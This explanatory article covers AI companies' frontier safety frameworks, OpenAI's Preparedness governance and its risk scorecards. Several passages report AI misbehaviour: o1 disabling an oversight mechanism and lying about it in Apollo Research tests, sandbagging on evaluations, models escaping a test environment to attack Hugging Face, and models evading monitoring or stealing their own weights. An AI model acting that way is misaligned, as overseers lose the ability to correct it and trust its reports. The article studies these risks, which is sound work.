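# How AI companies turn catastrophic risks into published frameworks, thresholds and scorecards

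## What is a frontier safety framework?

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. OpenAI calls its document the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind uses the title Frontier Safety Framework. In the industry, "frontier" models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence.

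Frontier safety frameworks cover less than the word "safety" might suggest. When Anthropic (2023) announced the first such policy, it limited the policy to cases where a model directly causes large-scale devastation. OpenAI (2023) assigned problems such as biased answers and invented facts to other parts of its safety work. A few companies' frameworks are broader, and NVIDIA's, for instance, includes unlawful discrimination at scale.

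AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as a terrorist asking it for help with a weapon. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against human intentions or values, even without a malicious user. The two risks call for different safeguards, because filtering users' requests does little to stop a model that misbehaves unprompted.

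Most of the promises in a company's framework are conditional. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls these promises "if-then commitments": if tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company will take specified measures before going further.

### Why companies began to write them in 2023

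In 2023 nobody could show that an existing model was catastrophically dangerous. Anthropic judged that its models might give instructions for building a bioweapon, but that these were either too unreliable to be useful or no better than what a search engine would find. OpenAI wrote that the scientific study of catastrophic risk had "fallen far short of where we need to be" and called its first estimates of risk levels speculative.

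However, a company that waited for proof of danger might get it only from a catastrophe. Some biologists had already argued that language models could remove obstacles that had held back earlier weapons programmes. Safeguards also take time to build. Anthropic expected that its next tier would need intense research and engineering to be ready in time, so a company that started work only after a dangerous model appeared would start too late. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, which they call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench a useless rule, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Companies face much the same dilemma when they decide whether to release a model.

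Frontier safety frameworks grew out of the idea that a developer should decide how to respond to dangerous abilities before there is evidence of them. The first general statement of this idea was *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a non-profit, then called ARC Evals, that tests models for such abilities. The paper proposed that a developer state which abilities its current protections could handle, test regularly for abilities beyond those, and stop deploying or scaling up its models if such abilities appeared before better protections were in place.

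Part of the appeal was that people who disagreed about the danger could agree on the policy. Those who think disaster is close should expect the tests to come back positive soon and development to halt, while those who think the worry is premature should expect negative results and little disruption. This works only if the tests are accurate, as METR noted, and it conceded that the science of such tests was very new. Bad tests could miss a real danger, leaving the first group without the halt they expected, or raise constant false alarms, causing the disruption the second group expected to avoid.

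METR also saw that cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones raced ahead, so it included an escape clause. A developer that judged its rivals' progress unacceptably risky, and that had exhausted other remedies, could continue if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Some readers worried that voluntary policies would replace law, and in October 2023 METR amended its page to say that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It saw them more as practice for regulation, in which companies would work out which tests and protections were feasible and lawmakers could then draw on the results. This has happened to a fair extent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, names laws in California, New York and the European Union that are partly based on company frameworks.

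The reasoning behind these frameworks has also spread well beyond the companies that started it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) is a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and other Chinese firms. It recommends prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment and setting capability thresholds in advance.

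### From risk category to decision

Companies' frameworks use different vocabularies, and some are more binding than others, but they follow the same sequence, from risk category to threat model, capability threshold, test, safeguard and decision. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA fit this sequence least closely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found no capability thresholds in them, in the sense used here.

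A company first chooses risk categories, which are broad areas where a model could do severe harm. METR found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Within each risk category, the company needs a threat model, which describes how a capability could lead to severe harm, including who acts, what they do and what results. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to be a threat model, because a tester wouldn't know what to look for.

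Companies use the threat model to derive a capability threshold, a described level of ability that calls for stated safeguards once a model reaches it. Google DeepMind, which explains the derivation most clearly, traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and then identifies the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause that harm. The threshold therefore describes what the model can do and does not estimate the probability of a disaster. Risk managers in aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk. AI companies typically do not, as Bengio and colleagues observe. It is hard to see how they could have set such limits with any confidence in 2023, when there was no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

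The next part of a framework is the tests, usually called evaluations. The main difficulty is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability so that the results do not understate it. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a question scores zero on it even if it knows the answer. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI committed to testing for the "worst known case". It would write prompts tailored to the task and also test versions of the model that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for the particular misuse, with no safeguards in place.

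Safeguards are measures that reduce the chance of harm. Some guard against misuse by the model's users, such as refusal training, monitoring of conversations, and restricted access for certain people or topics. Others protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Both kinds are necessary because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and can try to train it not to refuse.

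Finally, someone inside the company compares the test results with the threshold, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and decides whether to release the model, restrict it, delay it or stop work on it.

### An invented example

Suppose a company called Alder is preparing to release a model, Alder-4. Everything about Alder is made up, including the numbers, but the example's outline follows a biology illustration that METR gave in 2023.

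One of Alder's risk categories is biological weapons. Its threat model concerns a person working alone, with an undergraduate course in biology and a modest budget, who wants to start an outbreak of a known disease. Alder's advisers believe that the main obstacles for such people today are practical. Laboratory work goes wrong, and a beginner cannot tell why. A model that diagnosed each failure could supply the missing expertise, and thousands of people might die.

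From this Alder derives its threshold: the model can give a person with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what that person could get from textbooks and a search engine. The comparison at the end is essential, since without it an encyclopedia would cross the threshold. (OpenAI's 2025 wording for the equivalent level is similar, with the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.)

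Alder cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so it relies on indirect tests. One is a set of questions about failed experiments, on which human experts average 60%. Alder-4 scores 38%, but it declines to answer nearly half of the questions. When the testers make a version without refusal training and give it better prompts, the score rises to 71%. This elicitation moves the model from below the expert average to above it. Alder then runs an uplift study, a trial that compares people who have the model with people who do not. Eighty beginners plan a harmless procedure with similar practical difficulties. Nine of the 40 with only the internet produce a workable plan, compared with 21 of the 40 who also have the model.

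These results do not settle whether the model gives "meaningful help", because a harmless procedure is an imperfect stand-in for a dangerous one, and a plan on paper falls some way short of a laboratory result. Alder's reviewers conclude that they cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, so they decide to treat it as if it had. Bengio and colleagues report that several real developers did the same in 2025, applying stronger safeguards as a precaution to models that had set off early warnings or that the developers could not confidently place below a threshold.

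Alder now adds its safeguards. It trains the model to refuse hazardous biology questions, installs a second system that scans conversations and blocks dangerous ones, and tightens access to the model's weights. Outside specialists hired by Alder then try to break these safeguards. They find one way through, Alder closes it, and a second round of attacks fails. Alder's leadership approves release to the public but limits fuller biology access to laboratories whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

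Under METR's 2023 proposal, a developer that could not prevent misuse of a model would have to withhold it from everyone, including its own staff. If the developer could not protect the model's weights from theft, it would have to secure them as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security was adequate.

### Frameworks and system cards

The framework contains the rules. When the company releases a model, it also publishes a system card, which some companies call a "model card". The card gives the model's safety tests and their results, and explains how the company applied the framework's rules to that model. In the invented case, Alder's framework would contain the threshold and the duty to test for it. The system card for Alder-4 would contain the 71% score, the uplift study, the precautionary rating and the list of safeguards.

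A company has one framework in force at a time and issues a new system card with each major model. Readers easily confuse the two, partly because news coverage of a release tends to mention both. Anyone checking whether a company kept its word has to be careful to compare the card with the version of the framework in force at the time, because companies rewrite their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also committed to a third kind of document, the Risk Report, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models every three to six months.

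### First publications and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. At about the same time, the British government was urging companies to adopt "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, highlighted the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

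OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, written by a new internal team. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) again justified the framework by the prospect of risks beyond those of present-day models.

Four days later the practice spread from three companies to much of the industry, at least as a commitment. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI from the United States, Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

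The text they signed, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), follows the chain described above fairly closely. Each company agreed to assess its models' risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. It would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and describe how it would keep risks below them. If no mitigation could keep risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to assign responsibility internally and to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where information was sensitive.

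The voluntary commitments let companies define a threshold by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, as long as someone could assess whether a model had breached it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the commitments in the summit's press release but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

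Four more companies signed later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Ten of these were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had still not produced a document that METR recognised as a framework, ten months after the deadline. IBM and Samsung are partial exceptions because, according to METR's undated index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

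In 2026, companies have mostly revised existing frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

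## How did OpenAI's Preparedness team arise, and who decides today?

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, about two months before publishing the framework the team was to write and maintain. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, led the team. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, it would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks in four areas: persuasion aimed at individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help.

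The announcement called the planned document a Risk-Informed Development Policy. The same month, writing for the British government's AI safety summit, OpenAI (2023) called it a Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI said it had not used Anthropic's term, Responsible Scaling Policy, because a model can become much more capable without a large increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms, and it wanted its rules to apply however the improvement came about.

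OpenAI also ran a public contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse that its own staff might miss, partly to find recruits. It received hundreds of entries and offered the ten winners $25,000 each in credits for its services. The winning scenarios included crashing aircraft by interfering with radio frequencies and tampering with patients' medication doses. About 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, a category that OpenAI removed from the framework in 2025.

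### A third safety team

Two other teams at OpenAI already worked on safety. Safety Systems tried to make the company's current models safe to deploy. Superalignment, only a few months old, worked on controlling future AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023.

In a December talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) placed the three teams on a spectrum. Safety Systems, at one end, dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's products, and Superalignment, at the other, dealt with AI systems that themselves harm people. Preparedness covered the rest, which Madry described as "bad people doing bad things with AI".

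Preparedness and Safety Systems both dealt with misuse, but they had different tasks. Safety Systems built protections, while Preparedness measured how dangerous the models were, forecast how dangerous the next ones would be and worked out what the company should do at each level of risk. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), written for a US Senate forum, Mądry said he wanted to move the discussion of catastrophic risk beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements and predictions based on data.

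OpenAI already had one formal check on its most capable models, a Deployment Safety Board it ran jointly with Microsoft. Neither company could deploy a model above a certain capability level without the board's approval, and GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review. The board considered only deployment, while the new framework would also cover development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made the Preparedness team responsible for designing and running the tests, keeping the table of risk levels up to date and looking for dangers not yet on the list. Every month the team was to report to OpenAI's leadership, the board of directors and a new Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of staff from across the company.

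### Changes at the top

Madry led the Preparedness team for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it, days before a group of US senators wrote to the chief executive, Sam Altman, about safety concerns. OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team in May, the month both its leaders left. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, quoted a former senior employee who found Madry's removal particularly alarming and said he had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

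Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the team's daily work. In April 2025 Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had left the role three weeks earlier and become an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications. The next day, OpenAI published its rewritten framework, which he had helped prepare. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had recently put all governance under the SAG, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work, divided by functions such as evaluations and safety mitigations.

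OpenAI then partly reversed course. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to take the job in February 2026.

Five months later OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024 and whose work included the preparedness tests, left the company. The safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, who took the new role of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems.

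### The dispute of August 2026

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), The Next Web's account of that report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI called the change streamlining as it prepared to list its shares. The story was bigger because, weeks before the reported change, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In early August the company had also slowed work on a model whose hacking ability had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework.

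OpenAI denied the Financial Times report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". Engadget apologised for repeating the claim in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of self-improving AI. The Next Web also published the denial, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

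The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. Both say that specialists are responsible for separate risks, and neither names a successor to Scandinaro. They disagree about whether those specialists still form a team, which is hard to judge from outside and may partly depend on what counts as a team.

### The decision chain

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the staff who test a model report on its capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but do not decide what happens to the model. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions of release.

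The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision as "OpenAI Leadership". That person can approve or reject the SAG's recommendation and accept any remaining risk. The leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, since OpenAI specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster". The leadership appoints the SAG's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

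OpenAI does not name the members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in the framework. In April 2025 its spokesperson identified the chair as Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years and led the group for two months. The role is meant to rotate. Madry had said in 2023 that the SAG would include people from product and research as well as from the safety teams. When an audience member objected that a group made up only of OpenAI employees had a clear selection bias, Madry agreed that groupthink was a danger and said the group would also receive outside input. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to.

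The board oversees the leadership, mainly through its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced this committee in May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors leading it, so the CEO helped oversee his own decisions. Madry and four other senior employees were also members. That September the company turned it into an independent oversight committee of four directors, chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and no longer including Altman. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board would have the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and require reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

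This was still the arrangement in May 2026, when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new document refers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix for details of how the company governs deployment. The new document places the Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee risk for European purposes.

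### What changed from the 2023 text

OpenAI's board had the power to reverse decisions before the 2025 rewrite. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported that power as its main news, and OpenAI kept the wording almost unchanged. The rewrite made larger changes to how the board would learn about decisions it might want to reverse.

| | 2023 text | 2025 text |
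|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | The Preparedness team | Staff, with no Preparedness team named |
| Regular reports | Monthly, to the SAG, leadership and board | To the SAG, for each covered deployment |
| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Who makes the final decision | The CEO or a designate | The CEO or a designate |
| What the board receives | Documents, without having to ask | "Visibility" for its committee, which can require reports |
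| Who can reverse a decision | The board | The board |
| What employees can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary, on request, with limits |

The first row is relevant to the August 2026 dispute. OpenAI had already stopped naming a Preparedness team in its framework, so it could have disbanded the team without breaking or amending the framework.

The changes to reporting matter more. If the board hears every month from the people who ran the tests, it has a fair chance of noticing when they disagree with the CEO. A committee that has to request reports must first suspect that something is wrong. OpenAI's promises of September 2024 make up for some of this, because they include regular reports on technical assessments and contact between the committee and safety staff. But those promises are in an announcement, not the framework, and the briefings on major releases come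 from the company's leadership, whose decisions the committee is supposed to check. The 2025 text adds that any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, and OpenAI commits to investigate.

### One team or several?

The main argument for a separate team is independence. People who have spent months building a product want to release it, and testers who answer to them may feel pressure to explain away a bad result. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, where he had co-led the Superalignment team, he said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

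A single team can also see risks that cut across subjects. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods, which might get past the monitoring and confinement that the company uses to control all its other risks. A biologist testing for weapons knowledge would have no particular reason to look for this, even though the biology safeguards depend on that monitoring and confinement. Sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use, could also make test results unreliable in every domain. The three research leaders in OpenAI's August statement match the framework's three Tracked Categories, the areas the company measures for every covered model. OpenAI did not mention anyone there who was responsible for these cross-cutting problems, although Jain may well cover them herself.

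The case for domain teams is that they are closer to the work. The Next Web points out that a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", and that many security organisations have moved their analysts next to the engineers for this reason. Each domain also needs different expertise, since a person who can judge a virology protocol usually cannot judge a software exploit. The slowdown in August 2026 is some evidence that the new arrangement can still hold back a model. But it is a single case that came within weeks of the reported change, so the earlier team may have done much of the preparation. OpenAI had not said who decided on the slowdown.

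The separate team was probably less independent than this argument implies. OpenAI's leadership moved Madry to other work without public notice. The team's strongest protection on paper was a required monthly report to the board, and OpenAI removed that requirement in April 2025, more than a year before the reported break-up.

The domain leads may be less exposed to product pressure than critics feared. The Next Web worried that the judgement now rested with people inside the teams shipping the product, but OpenAI says the leads report to the head of safety. A conflict of interest is more likely one level higher, because Glaese oversees both research and safety and would be on both sides of any dispute between them. Regular reports directly to the Safety and Security Committee would probably do more for the testers' independence than a separate team without such reports.

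## How did OpenAI's first scorecard work?

OpenAI's first scorecard was a table showing a model's risk level in each of four areas, with and without safeguards. Those levels determined whether OpenAI could release the model or continue developing it, and how closely it had to guard the weights. OpenAI used this scheme from December 2023 until April 2025, when it switched to a version with two levels and no persuasion category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six systems for which OpenAI had already published findings: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5.

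The 2023 framework covered only catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm "many individuals". OpenAI did not specify how many. The definition included threats to humanity's survival but was not limited to them.

### Four categories and four levels

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk:

- **Cybersecurity:** use of the model to steal or tamper with data, or to disable computer systems.
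- **CBRN:** help with creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.
- **Persuasion:** convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. OpenAI also put tests of deception here.
- **Model autonomy:** acting without human help, including copying itself, acquiring resources and doing AI research.

OpenAI described these categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It kept them separate because a model might improve quickly at hacking and slowly at biology, and because each subject needs its own tests, experts and safeguards. It also admitted that the categories overlap and that it grouped them partly for convenience.

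Each category had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The levels for cybersecurity are listed below in simplified wording. An exploit is an attack method that uses a software flaw, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with tasks other than programming, such as translation, and cannot carry out meaningful parts of an attack | These tasks hold attackers back, but they take no very specialised skill |
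| Medium | Makes attackers much more productive, for example twice as fast, at key tasks such as turning a known flaw into an attack | Carrying out an attack is a scarce skill that people mostly learn from experience |
| High | Finds high-value exploits against well-defended targets and shows that they work, without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Attackers at many levels of skill could use such exploits |
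| Critical | Builds working zero-day exploits of every severity, in all software projects, without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | One person acting alone could cause a catastrophe, for instance by hacking military systems |

The risk levels reflect how much human skill an attack still requires. At Medium, the model helps a skilled attacker work faster. At High, it can do the attacker's work itself, and at Critical it can also plan the attack.

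The CBRN levels depended largely on who could use the model's help. Medium meant meaningful help for existing experts, High meant help for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, and Critical meant help for anyone at all. A model could also reach High or Critical by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat. For persuasion, OpenAI compared the model with human benchmarks, from a low-quality article at Low to a "country-wide change agent" at High. For autonomy, a model would be Critical if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, steal its own weights despite existing security, or conduct AI research entirely by itself.

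### Scoring before and after safeguards

OpenAI committed to running the same tests on two versions of each model. The pre-mitigation version had no safeguards, and testers tailored it to the misuse being tested. The post-mitigation version had safeguards, and testers again looked for the worst behaviour they could produce. OpenAI planned to test before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled.

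The framework contained a made-up scorecard to show the format. Its imaginary model scored Low for cybersecurity and CBRN, and safeguards lowered its scores for persuasion and autonomy from Medium to Low. The safeguards reduced the persuasiveness of the model's writing from that of a typical op-ed to that of a low-quality article.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023) that if the safeguard in this example only made the model refuse political requests, the model could still persuade people of many other things. A lower score after mitigation might therefore mean that the model had lost a dangerous ability, or just that it had refused to answer the test questions.

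A model's overall score was its highest score in any category. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated GPT-4o Low in three categories and borderline Medium in persuasion, which made the model Medium overall. The advantage of using the highest score instead of an average is that low scores in three categories can't hide a high score in the fourth. However, the overall label gives little information, because a model that is barely Medium in one category gets the same label as a model that is solidly Medium in all four.

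### The release, development and security rules

After mitigation, a model had to score Medium or below for OpenAI to deploy it, and High or below for OpenAI to develop it further.

If a model scored High for cybersecurity without safeguards but Medium with them, OpenAI could release it. If it stayed High, or only dropped from Critical to High, OpenAI could keep developing it but not release it. If it stayed Critical despite safeguards, OpenAI would have to stop developing it, except for work that made it safer. Restricting access to trusted users could count as a safeguard, so a model too dangerous for the public might still reach selected customers.

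If a model scored High in any category before mitigation, OpenAI had to harden its defences against theft of the weights. The score before mitigation was the right guide because a thief could remove or bypass the safeguards. OpenAI was vague about the defences, writing that they "might" include limiting access to a named list of people and running the model only in restricted environments. It left the assessment to its Security team.

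All three rules also applied to forecasts. In one of the framework's example scenarios, the Preparedness team discovers a better prompting method and predicts that the next model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then halts that model's training until it has safeguards that would keep the score at High or below. For Critical models, OpenAI also required dependable evidence that the model would not begin a Critical-level task unless someone explicitly told it to.

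### Unknown unknowns

OpenAI wrote that its list of categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". To find missing risks, the Preparedness team would follow new research and watch for misuse by real users. If it found a new danger, it would propose a category and levels, with the evidence for and against.

The made-up scorecard had a row for "Unknown Unknowns", rated Low. It is hard to see what evidence could support that rating. The scorecard OpenAI published with o3-mini had only the four named categories.

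Tests of o1 revealed behaviour that was a plausible candidate for a new scorecard category. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave o1 a goal that conflicted with its developers' wishes and told it to pursue that goal strongly. In 5% of trials, o1 tried to disable a mechanism that it believed was overseeing it, and it nearly always lied about this when questioned afterwards. Apollo had designed the scenarios to bring out such behaviour, and thought a catastrophe unlikely because o1 did not seem capable enough of acting on its own. OpenAI (2024) published the results in o1's system card, but separately from the Preparedness evaluations. The scorecard's four categories mostly measured what a model could do, either for someone or by itself, and had no obvious place for a model's inclination to work against its developers.

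### A real scorecard: deep research

Deep research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. Its scorecard, from February 2025, was the first in which OpenAI rated a model Medium for cybersecurity. The table compares it with three earlier scorecards, including the one for o3-mini in the *o3-mini System Card*.

| Category | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Deep research |
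|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| CBRN | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium (borderline) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Overall | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The bottom row never changes, although three of the four categories rose a level.

To reach these ratings, the Preparedness team used "indicators", test scores that suggest a particular risk level. When a model met or approached an indicator's threshold, the Safety Advisory Group looked more closely at the data and decided the model's level. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives the evidence for each category.

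Testers measured the model's cybersecurity skills with more than 100 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. Without web access, the model solved 82% of the high-school challenges, 55% of the college ones and 47% of the professional ones. On a slightly older set, o1 solved 46%, 13% and 13% respectively.

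With web access, the model did even better and solved 70% of the professional challenges, but it had often found hints or answers online. When OpenAI excluded the attempts in which this happened, the success rate for single attempts at these challenges fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, and web access then gave no clear advantage. Browsing had therefore helped mostly by providing hints or answers. Even with the excluded attempts counted, the model fell short of OpenAI's indicator for High.

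The framework defined Medium by how much faster a human attacker could work, and these challenges did not measure that. OpenAI acknowledged that the challenges differ from real attacks because the player has one clear task and a hint, and knows that a flaw exists. So to rate the model Medium, OpenAI had to infer from its puzzle-solving that it would be useful to criminals. This was reasonable given how far the scores had risen, but OpenAI did not state the score at which Medium or High began, so outsiders could not check how close the model was to either.

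OpenAI rated the model Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. On questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, the best version scored 28%, while the median scientist with a PhD scored 42%. On an unpublished multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, the model scored about 70%, which was higher than most individual experts but lower than their combined answers (80%). Outside biosecurity specialists tried 31 scenarios for designing new threats, and none reached High. But OpenAI warned that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which is the threshold for High. OpenAI could say less about nuclear and radiological risks because its tests for them used no classified information.

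To assess persuasion, OpenAI compared the model's arguments with replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. A randomly chosen argument from the model had roughly an 80–90% chance of being more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply. This was well above the standard for Medium, "typical" human writing, but the framework's next level was a country-wide change agent. OpenAI added that the model was too slow and costly for a mass campaign, and that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion.

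In the **model autonomy** category, the model fixed 68% of a set of real software issues, which matched the framework's description of Medium as the ability to carry out well-specified coding tasks. It did much worse at open-ended work, earning at least a bronze medal in 11% of a set of machine-learning competitions. OpenAI concluded that the model lacked the research ability required for High.

The Safety Advisory Group rated deep research Medium overall, so the release rule allowed OpenAI to deploy it. The company first offered the tool to Pro subscribers and ran more tests before widening access.

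Safeguards made no difference to the ratings. Without them, deep research scored above 20% at every stage of a test on creating biological threats. With them, it refused the practical stages completely and scored zero, yet its CBRN rating was still Medium. OpenAI had said of o1 that it kept the two ratings equal "to err on the side of caution". This was cautious, but it also means that all four models in the table were already at Medium or below without safeguards. The release rule would have let OpenAI deploy them without any, so these scorecards never tested the hardest part of the scheme, which was deciding whether safeguards had turned a High model into a Medium one.

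The ratings could also be too low. OpenAI called its results a lower bound. It rated o1 Low for autonomy, but METR's work on an early version of the model suggests that tests could understate its abilities. After METR adapted the software through which o1 used tools, the model did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR did not consider this a good upper limit, because it judged that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, such as not using the tools correctly.

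### Contemporary criticism

Many early readers liked the framework's structure but thought the thresholds for its upper levels were too high. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, at first called its publication a good day for AI safety. A day later he mostly retracted his praise, because he thought a system could plausibly kill everyone without being Critical in any category. Mowshowitz objected to the phrase "all software projects" in the cybersecurity risk levels. Read literally, that part of the definition would exclude a model that could break into nearly all of the world's software. He suggested "a majority" or even "a substantial percentage" instead.

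OpenAI said that the levels were speculative and that it would refine them. The framework included a procedure for refining them, but no method for deciding whether a level was too high. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, proposed that OpenAI decide this by estimating the likelihood and severity of the harm each level could lead to. In one of its scenarios, an employee leaks a model and a terrorist eventually uses it to kill 1% of the population. Such estimates would be very rough, but OpenAI and its critics could then debate specific claims.

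Mowshowitz's strongest objection was to the development rule. He argued that by the time a model tests as Critical, it already exists and might be dangerous during training or while engineers are still adding safeguards. He wanted OpenAI to stop when further training could plausibly produce such a model. The rule on forecasts partly met this objection by requiring safeguards by the time the model became Critical. But it depended on OpenAI predicting the jump correctly, and it still let OpenAI train a Critical model if the company trusted the safeguards.

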